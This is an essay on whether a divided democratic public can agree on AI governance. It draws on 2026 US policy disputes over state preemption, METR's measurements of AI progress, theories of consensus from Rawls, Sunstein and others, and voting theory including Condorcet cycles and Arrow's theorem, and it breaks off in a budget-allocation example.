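# Can a divided public agree on how to govern AI?

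## The problem and the case for doubting that agreement is possible

AI governance consists of the laws, agencies, standards, agreements and company rules that determine how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). In a democracy, the public ought to have the last word on it, at least through the people it elects. But free societies are marked by pluralism, the lasting presence of people with different values, interests and beliefs, which liberal philosophers have generally treated as the normal result of letting people think for themselves. The question is whether people who want different things from AI, and who know very different amounts about it, can still settle on rules coherent enough for a government to act on.

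The United States at the end of 2026 illustrates the difficulty. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters in one November exit poll said AI and data centers (the large computing sites on which AI runs) were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". Voters who care about an issue and mostly lean the same way would normally expect a law, but a month after the election AP found no clear consensus in Congress on which core ideas could make it into one.

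### What a society must decide, and who decides

Proposals for governing AI differ on who may build it. Most concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence. An advocacy group called Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the companies continue but place duties on them. It covers only developers who train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

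If companies are allowed to build AI, someone has to decide which checks apply to them. AP lists federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reporting, transparency rules, and a "kill switch" that would let a company stop its own system after a breach. These can be combined, but each has its own drawbacks and opponents.

People can also disagree about who bears AI's harms and who receives its gains. Data centers use a great deal of electricity, and part of the cost can fall on other customers. A House bill described by Crowell & Moring would prevent this by making data center owners pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure they require. Job losses caused by AI raise the same issue on a larger scale. Kornbluh (2026) notes in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion,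 which made hundreds of its employees worth more than $100 million each. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, suggests that the public would share in the gains through taxes. Its economist estimates that a single national rulebook would raise about $561 billion in extra federal revenue through 2035, though Broadband Breakfast points out that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast firms adopt AI.

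No single body settles these questions. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. State legislatures introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, by CCIA's count. Federal agencies act as well. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and how the government lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. An executive order of December 2025 told a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, which leaves part of the question to judges. Companies also decide a good deal by default. Six of their chief executives signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 that provides for internal and external auditors.

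These bodies also fight over which of them gets to decide. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, wrote a bill that would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A state House committee approved it without dissent. The White House, also Republican, wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. The larger dispute is over preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject.

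### Three sources of disagreement

People may disagree about an AI rule because they have different interests, different values, or different beliefs about the facts. The distinction matters because what would resolve one kind of disagreement may not help with another.

The dispute over federal preemption of state AI laws is mostly a conflict of interests. At a panel in Washington in December 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, argued for one national standard, and Fiefia argued for leaving the states their authority. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that both accepted that AI needs more oversight. But without one national standard, companies that operate nationwide would have to comply with fifty sets of rules, and Fiefia's job is to write the rules for one state. The two men can disagree without either being mistaken or having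 unusual values. Disputes like this leave room for a bargain, in which the companies might accept requirements such as audits and incident reports in return for a uniform rule.

DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, which reports an address by Claudia Chwalisz, gives facial recognition in schools as an example of a choice that engineering cannot settle. Two parents with children in the same class might agree about how often the cameras make mistakes and how many intruders they would catch, but still disagree because their values differ. One thinks the added safety is worth it, and the other thinks that no child should grow up under constant watch. Better accuracy figures wouldn't change either parent's mind, and offering the second parent money would probably insult her.

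Even specialists disagree about the facts. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and reported in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The comparison covers well-defined tasks, and METR put the true figure somewhere between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, now expects 2027 to bring an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI builds ever better AI. Naam, however, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show that AI is far less capable at real work than popular benchmarks imply.

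Evidence could in principle settle the factual dispute, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, on the ground that it was proprietary and could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who complained that the report was "missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is among the most alarmed, also asked for far more concrete evidence. The dispute lasts partly because the company holding the evidence both camps want has a financial interest in withholding it.

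Most real disputes mix conflicting interests with different beliefs about the facts. Two people might both tell a pollster that they oppose a pause in AI development, one because he owns shares in a chip company and the other because she puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million. She would happily accept a pause if she thought the danger were real, so a good safety report would change her answer but not his.

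### The pessimistic argument

The following case for doubting that a public so divided can ever agree is a reconstruction. Its premises come from several fields, including political philosophy, the economics of regulation, the mathematical study of voting, game theory and the study of technology policy, and people who defend one premise often reject another.

1. People want incompatible things from AI.
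2. Those who know most about AI have a stake in the answer.
3. No voting rule turns every set of preferences into a coherent choice.
4. Shared aims do not ensure joint action.
5. Dissenters cannot leave.
6. AI changes faster than democracies decide.

Therefore no coherent and legitimate consensus on AI governance will come in time.

"Coherent" here means the decisions do not contradict one another or run in a circle. "Legitimate" means even the people who lose have reason to accept the result because of how the society reached it.

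Premise 3 is a logical claim. One can prove that any voting rule that meets a short list of fairness conditions will fail for some combination of individual preferences; the voting paradoxes are the best-known illustrations. A survey couldn't refute this, but it could show that people's actual preferences about AI are not among those combinations, so the premise supports a conclusion about AI only when combined with evidence about those preferences. Premise 4 is also logical, in the modest form given here. One can prove that shared aims don't *ensure* joint action by describing a single consistent situation in which everybody wants the same outcome but each does better by acting against it. Whether AI companies and governments are in such a situation is an empirical question.

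Premises 1, 2, 5 and 6 are entirely empirical. Each could hold in one country but not another, or for superintelligence but not for cameras in schools. Premise 5 draws on the study of exit and voice (leaving an arrangement one dislikes, or trying to change it from within), and whether it is true depends on how far a person can live and work without AI.

The premises challenge different parts of the conclusion, so the argument does not need all of them to be true. Premise 3 threatens coherence, while premises 2 and 5 threaten legitimacy. Premise 4 would leave a society stuck even if everyone agreed on the goal, and premise 6 concerns the words "in time". Only premise 3 depends heavily on another, premise 1, which says that voters do not all rank the options the same way. If they did, a sensible voting rule would produce a coherent result.

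The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises, because all six could be true and the public could still reach a consensus. Even if no rule works for every set of preferences, one could work for ours, and shared aims can lead to action without guaranteeing it. The argument is better read as a forecast, in which each premise lowers the odds of consensus, than as a proof. That makes it weaker than it looks as a numbered list, but the odds could still be low enough to worry about.

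### The pace of AI and the pace of lawmaking

Premise 6 is the easiest to quantify. METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, which is the task length, measured in the time a human expert needs, at which an AI system has a given probability of success, usually 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people attempt most of the tasks while timed, to establish how long each task is, and the AI model then tries every task six times. METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-4, from March 2023, had a time horizon of about four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had one of about 12 hours.

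In METR's original data, for 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. More recent progress looks faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an account by MIT Technology Review, reports a doubling time of four months and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially in METR's November 2026 update.

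The measurements are very uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". As of January, METR (2026) had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and had estimated the rest. By May it was warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The tasks are also tidy, and a computer can mark them automatically. When METR asked models in the November update to design new tests for AI, which calls for judgment, its staff found none of the designs useful.

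No standard figure exists for how long a democracy takes to pass a law about AI, so the preemption dispute serves as an example here. On July 1, 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The executive order against state laws followed in December, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard. A bipartisan House draft in June proposed a three-year preemption, and a safety group criticized the draft as too weak on the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. In November Trahan published a revised outline that would let stricter state laws stand, but Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,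 2026). In early December lawmakers still had not agreed whether federal rules should override state ones at all.

That is 17 months without a statute. Over that period, the time horizon would grow about 19-fold if it doubled every four months (2^(17/4)) and about fivefold if it doubled every seven months (2^(17/7)). The gap between these estimates shows how uncertain the exact number is, but either increase would change what the legislators are trying to regulate.

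Someone who shares Naam's doubts can set the benchmark aside and look at real work. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its AI agents completed without help 23% of research tasks of two to four human hours in March 2026 and 46% in October. This is a company's account of itself. It supports Naam on the level of ability, because success on fewer than half of such tasks is a long way from 12 hours. But by the same estimate, the success rate doubled in seven months. Experts who only have to describe AI also struggle to keep up. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025) that they had to update their international safety report nine months after the first edition.

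Premise 6 looks right about Congress but less obviously right about "democracies" in general. Connecticut's legislature held a committee hearing on a broad AI bill on March 4, 2026. By May 7 CCIA was asking the governor for a veto, but he signed the bill. The Commerce Department also moved quickly against Anthropic. But legal scholars whom Ramzanali and Lenhart cite regard this kind of presidential regulation as less transparent, less accountable and less stable than a statute, so the government gave up some of the legitimacy that the argument is about in order to act quickly. A law also doesn't have to change each time the technology does. A duty to report serious incidents should stay useful for a long time, whereas a threshold such as 10^26 operations could miss dangerous models once developers learn to do more with less computing.

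Many people accept premise 6 and still think agreement is possible. Phil Aroneanu, who runs Irreplaceable, wants the pause in development partly to give Congress time to write good laws. Fiefia objects to a three-year preemption because "three years is a lifetime in AI", and would rather let the states experiment. Kornbluh wants a quicker democratic procedure. These proposals would take policy in different directions, so a public that wanted to act on premise 6 would first have to choose among them.

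## What counts as a consensus, and whether one is needed

People who claim that the public agrees on AI governance, or never will, can mean different things by agreement. They may mean that everyone supports a law, that most people do, that people support it for good reasons, or that even its opponents accept how the legislature passed it. The same law can meet some of these definitions and not others.

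Suppose a bill would require every frontier developer to submit its models to outside auditors before release. Ruth supports it because she fears AI could cause human extinction. Leon supports it because he fears AI systems will discriminate against job and loan applicants. Dale doesn't worry much about either danger, but he distrusts large companies and wants someone to check on them. All three can support the bill as long as it requires "audits" without defining them.

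Once drafting begins, Ruth and Leon disagree about how auditors should divide their limited time. Time spent testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon can't be spent testing whether it treats job applicants fairly. Ruth also wants the most dangerous findings kept secret, because an attacker could use them as instructions. Dale wants everything published and fears redactions like the ones Anthropic made to METR's report.

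### Unanimity and majority support

Unanimity means that every member of the society supports the measure. It is unworkable as a rule for passing laws here, because the members include people who own and run the frontier developers, and any one of them could block the audits. Philosophers mostly use unanimity as a test of legitimacy. *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a social contract theory as an attempt to show that a society's members have reason to endorse and comply with its fundamental rules. A chief executive could lobby against audits and still have reason to accept them, since they would also bind his competitors. So every member could have reason to accept a measure even if the actual vote on it is divided.

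Majority support is easier to get, and it can survive the loss of some supporters. But audits in general may have majority support even if no particular audit does. Suppose Ruth, Leon and Dale each stand for a quarter of the voters, and the remaining quarter opposes all audits. The general idea has 75% support. If a bill covers only catastrophic dangers and Leon's quarter drops out, support falls to 50%, which is not a majority. If the bill also keeps the results secret and Dale's quarter drops out, support falls to 25%. Many people would stick with a bill that gave them less than they wanted, but a poll about "audits" couldn't measure how many.

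### Agreement on principle, and truces

The political philosopher John Rawls wanted a consensus more stable than a temporary majority. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he describes people who support the same rules for different reasons of principle. In his main example, one person accepts the basic liberties because her religion leads her to toleration. Another accepts them because he shares the moral philosophy of Kant or Mill. A third has no wider doctrine behind her view and thinks that the political values these liberties express normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. Rawls compares the shared principles to theorems that people can derive from different premises.

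Rawls contrasts an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, a truce that lasts only as long as the balance of power. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century both believed that a ruler had a duty to suppress heresy, so they tolerated each other only where neither side could win. Rawls's test is whether each group would still support the rule if that group became dominant.

A bargain over preemption, in which companies accept audits in return for a uniform national rule, would be a modus vivendi, because the companies would have no reason to keep the audits once they had the votes to repeal them. Ruth and Leon's alliance might be one too. If Ruth's side won a large majority and promptly removed the discrimination tests from the law, that would show she had only tolerated them.

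An audit bill is strictly too narrow to be the object of an overlapping consensus, which for Rawls concerns a conception of justice for a society's basic institutions. But Ruth, Leon and Dale could share a principle behind the bill, such as that whoever exposes others to serious harm must answer to them. Ruth might accept it because nobody should gamble with other people's lives, Leon because everyone deserves equal treatment, and Dale because private power needs a check. They would still agree on the principle while quarrelling over time and secrecy, since neither quarrel gives any of them a reason to abandon it, but the principle wouldn't settle either quarrel.

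The political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer make a similar complaint about Rawls in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006). They take up an example from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in which Christians, secular followers of Locke, Kantians and followers of Mill all affirm religious toleration. Waldron thinks the four groups' reasons lead to different kinds of toleration, and so to different conclusions about what to do in exactly the disputes that toleration is supposed to resolve. Dryzek and Niemeyer add that all four groups are some kind of liberal, so we can learn little about deeper divisions from their agreement.

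Rawls thought that agreement on principles was worthless without agreement on how to assess evidence. He proposed relying on common sense and uncontroversial scientific findings. Scientists disagree about whether AI could cause extinction, so by this standard Ruth couldn't treat her forecast as common ground. She could still argue that the uncertainty is a reason to send in auditors. Rawls was writing about basic justice, so perhaps looser standards are enough for an ordinary statute. But if Ruth and Dale share no standard of evidence, they won't be able to agree on whether an audit has found anything.

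A truce can also grow into an agreement that people value. On Rawls's account, people first accept toleration reluctantly, because the alternative is endless civil strife. Most of them have never worked out exactly how their religion or philosophy bears on politics, so they can come to value the arrangement for what it does. Trust builds as each side sees the other keep its word. If people later notice a conflict between the arrangement and their wider beliefs, they may adjust the beliefs. This is plausible as history, but Rawls expected it to take generations. Companies that accept audits only as a truce would have to come to value them much faster, or the truce would have to last a very long time.

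### Agreement on a measure without agreement on its grounds

Rawls was mainly interested in people who disagree about particulars but can agree on abstractions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein was more interested in the reverse. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), he calls an agreement "incompletely theorized" when people settle on a result, and on modest reasons for it, without agreeing on the deeper theory. For example, three people can vote for the same law protecting endangered species, one out of duty to nature, another because the species keep ecosystems stable, and a third because an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

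His best example is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people urged the commission to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others urged it to set whatever sentences would deter crime at an acceptable cost, but nobody had evidence that linked small changes in sentences to changes in crime. So the commission gave up on theory and based the guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given in the past.

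Sunstein thinks that such agreements let busy people get on with their work and leave room for them to change their minds later. He also thinks they are easier on the losers, who lose "a decision, but not the world", because nobody has officially rejected their deepest convictions. Ruth might object that, in her case, the world is at stake. Sunstein admits that agreement doesn't make a result good, and that the commission may have built old ignorance and prejudice into its guidelines. The commission also relied on a long record of past sentences, and auditors of frontier AI have no comparable record to average.

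Ruth, Leon and Dale have an incompletely theorized agreement as long as they support the same audits. But deciding what the auditors should look for would require the reasons they set aside. They could postpone this problem with another kind of incomplete agreement Sunstein describes, in which legislators settle on a general standard and leave its meaning to others. Congress created large regulatory agencies partly this way, instructing them to make "feasible" or "reasonable" rules. A law requiring "reasonable" audits would probably keep all three in agreement through the vote, but the same dispute would then resume inside the agency.

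Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, apply Sunstein's idea to AI policy, where researchers were split between those who worked on present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who worked on the long-term dangers of advanced AI. They recommend an incompletely theorized agreement when a disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. For example, both camps might support norms against careless publication of AI research, the first because criminals could misuse the results today and the second because of what more advanced systems might do later. Both might also support limits on military AI or action against AI-generated disinformation.

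Stix and Maas base part of their case on history. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s stayed united on concrete policy goals, persuaded officials, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such systems. Nanotechnology researchers let a public feud define their field in 2003 and, Stix and Maas suggest, missed a chance to shape policy. A few chosen cases can't show that unity caused the different outcomes. They also concern experts, who, unlike the voters of a large country, can meet and negotiate a common position.

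Stix and Maas acknowledge the drawbacks. Because the parties never examine their disagreement, they don't know where their alliance will end, and a change in AI could break it without warning. Agreeing early on one policy might also end a discussion that would have led both camps to prefer another. And the parties may find that they have agreed only on a phrase, such as "responsible AI development", that doesn't commit them to any action. In response, Stix and Maas propose tying the agreement to concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

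Naming specific tests deals with the empty phrases but makes the problem of change worse, because the tests go out of date, as METR's time-horizon tasks have begun to. Stix and Maas hope for rules that don't depend on the current state of the technology, and a duty to report incidents may be one such rule. Audits are harder because someone has to keep choosing the tests. So Ruth and Leon would need to agree on the first list of tests, and on who chooses later ones and how.

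### Agreement on what the dispute is about

Meta-agreement is agreement on what a dispute is about and which options and considerations count, without agreement on the answer. Dryzek and Niemeyer, who call it meta-consensus, start from the observation that a person's preference for a policy rests on values and on beliefs about what the policy will do. People can agree fully on any of these, or they can reach a weaker agreement that leaves the disagreement in place. Their scheme looks like this when applied to the audits:

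| | Full agreement | Meta-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Ruth, Leon and Dale give safety, fairness and control over companies the same weights | Each accepts the others' values as legitimate |
| Beliefs | They expect the same results from an audit | Each finds the others' expectations credible |
| Preferences | They want the same audit | They agree on what they are choosing between |

People can easily keep a meta-agreement while disagreeing about the trade-offs. Ruth can vote to give most of the auditors' time to catastrophic risks while accepting that Leon's concern is a proper one. The group still has to turn votes into a decision, and meta-agreement may help with that too. *Two Concepts of Agreement* (List, 2002) treats it as one way around the mathematical results that make collective decisions look impossible. For instance, if everyone sees the options as lying on a single line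 from lax to strict, majority voting is much less likely to produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Researchers can also measure something close to it with the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists have tried on nineteen citizens' assemblies and similar events (Flechtner 2026, *The Deliberative Deficit*). Participants rate a few dozen statements about an issue and rank a handful of policies. For each pair of participants, the researchers calculate the correlation between their ratings and the correlation between their rankings, then take the gap between the two. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap. Two allies with correlations of 0.8 on the statements and 0.7 on the policies have a gap of 0.1, so the index for that pair is 0.8. Two opponents with correlations of −0.6 and −0.5 also get 0.8, because they disagree nearly as much about the policies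 as about the considerations behind them.

A high score doesn't quite capture what Dryzek and Niemeyer have in mind, because two people could disagree in a perfectly consistent way and still regard each other's values as contemptible. But the index does separate shared reasoning from shared conclusions. Flechtner points out that a group can have either without the other. In an incompletely theorized agreement, for example, people share conclusions but not reasoning.

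### Arguments that consensus is the wrong goal

Waldron thinks a democracy should expect disagreement to last, including disagreement about justice, and should decide anyway. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he argues that politics exists because people need a common course of action but disagree about which one to take. Majority decision is fair, in his view, because it gives each person's view as much weight as it can have without giving anyone else's less, and it doesn't require the losers to pretend they were persuaded. Leaving hard questions to judges doesn't avoid the problem, since judges who disagree also vote. On this view, Ruth, Leon and Dale need a fair vote rather than a shared theory of audits, and the two who lose should respect the result.

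The best answer is that a majority decision depends on an earlier agreement about whose majority counts. In the preemption dispute, a majority in Utah and a majority in Congress could each claim the right to decide, and a vote can't settle which of them should hold the vote. Waldron could say that people will disagree about any procedure and will have to settle that too. This is true, but it doesn't help much when two legislatures claim the same power. Accepting a majority decision is also harder for the losers when they can't try again. If Leon loses, he can campaign to change the law at the next election, although some applicants will have suffered in the meantime. Ruth will have no next election to campaign in if she loses and is right about extinction.

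The political theorist Chantal Mouffe has a different objection, which Dryzek and Niemeyer describe. She thinks conflict is a permanent part of politics, and that aiming for a rational consensus hides both that conflict and the exclusion of people who don't fit. She would rather opponents keep fighting but treat each other as legitimate adversaries. Another critic, Iris Marion Young, argued that appeals to the common good tend to favor the powerful, because disadvantaged people are asked to set their particular grievances aside.

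This worry also applies to how AI models are trained. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) discusses a project that asked 30 community organizations what makes a public space inclusive. Participants produced 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria. People then compared images by those criteria, and the developers combined their judgments by majority vote to train an image model. People preferred the new model's images more often than the old one's, but they also often chose neither. A neutral answer might mean that the images were equally good or that the question made no sense to the person answering, and a forced choice between two images would lose that difference. The case comes from Mushkani's own research and can illustrate the danger, but it doesn't show how common it is. The same thing could happen to Leon if engineers decided what counts as discrimination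 before asking the people who face it.

Dryzek and Niemeyer answer that Mouffe and Young need some agreement themselves. Mouffe wants to challenge differences that involve subordination, so she needs a standard for which claims deserve respect, and that would be a form of meta-agreement. I find no way for her to avoid this, but much of her complaint still holds, because powerful people can also shape which claims count. Dryzek and Niemeyer accept that one has to examine how people reached a meta-agreement and what it contains. For audits, that could mean publishing dissenting opinions and letting affected people challenge the categories auditors use.

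Decentralists would avoid the need for a national consensus by letting jurisdictions choose their own rules. If 70% of people in one state favor audits and 70% in another state of equal size oppose them, any single rule leaves half of the people with a policy they oppose, whereas separate rules leave only 30% with one. Separate rules also produce evidence about what works, which is why Fiefia wants states to be able to experiment. Justice Louis Brandeis made the classic case for this in a 1932 Supreme Court dissent, writing that a state could try new policies without risk to the rest of the country.

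That last condition is a problem for the argument. Whether a school uses facial recognition mostly affects the people in that school. A frontier model trained in a state without audits is available everywhere, and if Ruth is right, so are its dangers. A decentralist can reply that one strict state could protect all the others, because a developer might not build a separate model for each state. But that state would then have made the choice for everyone, which decentralization was supposed to prevent. Decentralization suits many uses of AI better than it suits the training of frontier models, and people would still have to agree on which questions to decentralize.

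### A graded standard

It is more useful to ask how much agreement exists on a given question about AI than whether there is a consensus. Three grades of agreement are enough for most purposes.

A public agrees on aims when most people, including most in each of the main camps, want the same result. Schruers and Fiefia agree at least on an aim, since both accept that AI needs more oversight. Such agreement gives a legislature a reason to act but doesn't determine what it should enact.

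The public agrees on instruments when a majority supports the same specific measure after learning what it would cost and what it would displace. For audits, people would have to know what the auditors will test, who will pay them and who will see the results. Their reasons for supporting the measure can differ, as Sunstein allows. Support for "audits" in the abstract isn't enough, because Ruth, Leon and Dale would all have told a pollster they favored them.

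A procedure is accepted when people who lose a decision comply with it and try to reverse it by lawful means, and when the winners keep the procedure even if they could abolish it. The second condition applies Rawls's test to the procedure instead of the decision. For AI, the procedure must also settle who may revise the rules as the technology changes.

A country could have an accepted procedure without agreeing on any aims, which is roughly the situation Waldron describes. Majority support for an instrument and an accepted procedure for revising it should usually be enough for a government to act coherently on AI. Unanimity and a shared theory aren't necessary. Schruers and Fiefia don't yet meet this standard, because they still disagree about whether Congress or the states should decide.

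## Whether majority decisions about AI can be coherent

It seems easy to find out whether a measure has majority support, since one only has to count the people who favor it. But with three or more measures on offer, each of them may lose to another. Suppose a country is choosing between licensing (L), under which an agency must approve every frontier model and can halt its training; audits and liability (A), under which developers admit outside auditors and pay for the harm their models do; and few rules (F), which leaves developers under existing law. Three equal groups of voters rank the options like this:

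| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's group | L | A | F |
| Dale's group | A | F | L |
| Nina's group | F | L | A |

Ruth fears extinction and wants as much control over developers as she can get. Dale wants someone to check on large companies, but he likes licensing least because he expects those companies to get the licenses and their smaller rivals to go without. Nina likes the loosest policy best, yet she prefers the strictest one to the moderate one. She thinks audits and lawsuits would slow every developer down but give little protection, since a dangerous model could still get through. If developers are going to be slowed down anyway, she wants the government at least to be able to stop the model.

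The voters compare the options two at a time. Ruth's and Nina's groups prefer L to A, Ruth's and Dale's prefer A to F, and Dale's and Nina's prefer F to L. So L beats A, A beats F and F beats L, each by two to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785. An option that would beat every other one head to head is called a Condorcet winner, and there isn't one here, although every voter has a sensible ranking.

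When majority preferences form a cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome, because the option left out of the first vote always wins. If the chair of a legislature puts L against A first, L wins and then loses to F. If A faces F first, A wins and then loses to L. If F faces L first, F wins and then loses to A. A chair who wanted licensing could therefore put A against F first, then truthfully say that two-thirds voted for licensing in the final vote.

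### Arrow's theorem

A different voting rule might seem to be the answer. The economist Kenneth Arrow, then still a graduate student, asked which rules could turn any set of individual rankings into a ranking for society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that such a rule might have to meet:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of rankings people could have, including ones like Nina's.
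- Social ordering: it always ranks the options from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never produces a cycle.
- Unanimity: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does society.
- No dictator: there is no single person whose strict preferences society always shares, whatever everyone else wants.
- Independence: society's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

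Arrow proved that no rule can meet all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting between pairs can violate the social ordering condition because it can produce a cycle, and any rule that always meets this condition must break one of the others.

The Borda count, for example, violates independence. With three options, each voter gives two points to her first choice, one to her second and none to her last. In the example, L, A and F would tie instead of forming a cycle. But suppose Nina's group comes to prefer A to L, making its ranking F, A, L. If each group counts as one voter, A now gets four points, F gets three and L gets two. F has moved ahead of L, even though nobody has changed their mind about F and L.

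This may not be a fault. According to the encyclopedia, the political scientist Gerry Mackie objects that the independence condition excludes relevant information. In the 2000 US presidential election, the condition would require society's ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush to ignore what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was also on the ballot. The best argument for the condition is that rules that violate it give people a reason to lie about their preferences. Under the Borda count, Nina's group could turn a defeat into a three-way tie by pretending that it still ranked audits last.

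Premise 3 of the pessimistic argument rests on Arrow's theorem, which is narrower than its reputation suggests. The theorem doesn't establish how often people have the preferences that cause trouble, and it doesn't apply to a choice between two options, where ordinary majority voting meets all the conditions. It also covers only rules that use rankings, which can't show that Ruth thinks humanity's survival is at stake while Dale merely finds licensing unfair. A rule that lets voters grade each option uses more information and can escape the theorem. But Arrow doubted that anyone could meaningfully compare the strength of different people's preferences, and voters can always exaggerate to gain influence.

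### When the options lie on a line

Nina's change of mind also removes the cycle. Her group now ranks few rules first, audits second and licensing third, so audits beat licensing with the votes of Dale's and Nina's groups and beat few rules with the votes of Ruth's and Dale's. Audits are now the Condorcet winner, although only a third of the voters put them first.

This works because the voters' preferences have become single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when one can arrange the options along a line so that every voter has a favorite and likes the other options less the farther they are from it in either direction. Here the line runs from strict to lax: L, A, F. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences along the same line, majority voting produces a ranking with no cycle. The winner is the favorite of the median voter,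 who has as many voters' favorites on one side of hers as on the other. (The odd number rules out ties.)

Nina's original ranking didn't fit the line because she ranked the middle option last. Rearranging the options wouldn't have helped. Rankings of three options fit a line only if no one ranks the middle option last, and in the original example every option was some group's last choice.

Black's theorem only requires Ruth, Dale and Nina to see the choice as one between more and less strictness, which is a kind of meta-agreement. They can still disagree about which policy to choose.

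A few voters who don't fit the line usually don't cause a cycle. If Nina's group were split between her old ranking and her new one, licensing would beat audits only if more than half of the group kept the old one. But when other voters are closely divided, a tiny minority can cause a cycle. Suppose 49% of the country ranks the options as Ruth does, 49% ranks them as Dale does, and 2% ranks them as Nina first did. Licensing beats audits by 51 to 49, audits beat few rules by 98 to 2, and few rules beat licensing by 51 to 49. The majority preferences form a cycle again, although 98% of voters fit the line.

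Even without a cycle, a country can fail to choose the option that a majority prefers to each of the others. Alaska's August 2022 special election for Congress used instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and passes those ballots to the voters' next choices. Todd and Volić (2026) report in *BallotRank* that Nick Begich would have beaten either rival head to head, but he had the fewest first choices and was eliminated first. An audit law could lose the same way if many people found it acceptable but few liked it best.

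Opponents of a bill in a legislature can also create the appearance of a cycle by voting against their own preferences. Suppose Congress votes first on whether to replace an audit bill with a licensing bill, and then on whether to pass the result or keep few rules. Suppose also that legislators mirror the voters, and that Nina's side likes few rules best and licensing least. If everyone votes honestly, the audit bill survives the first round and passes. But if Nina's side votes for licensing in the first round, licensing wins with the help of Ruth's side and then loses to few rules. To prevent this, Ruth's side would have to anticipate it and vote against licensing, its own favorite policy.

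### Several issues at once

Strictness is only one of the things people care about in AI policy. Someone concerned mainly about rivalry with China might judge policies by how well they keep American companies ahead. He might rank few rules first, licensing second because an agency could protect a handful of national champions, and audits last because they could expose trade secrets. Nina's original ranking was the same, but for a different reason. Someone who fears for her job might judge policies by how much they would slow automation, and someone living near a data center might judge them by their effect on his electricity bill. Each of these people could arrange the options along a line, but the order would be based on a different concern.

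The problem is worse when voters must decide how to divide money. Suppose a tax on AI companies raises $100 billion, and three equal groups of voters each care only about funding a different cause.

| Proposal | Retraining | Power grid | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $50 billion | $50 billion | $0 |
| Y | $60 billion | $0 | $40 billion |
| Z | $0 | $45 billion | $55 billion |

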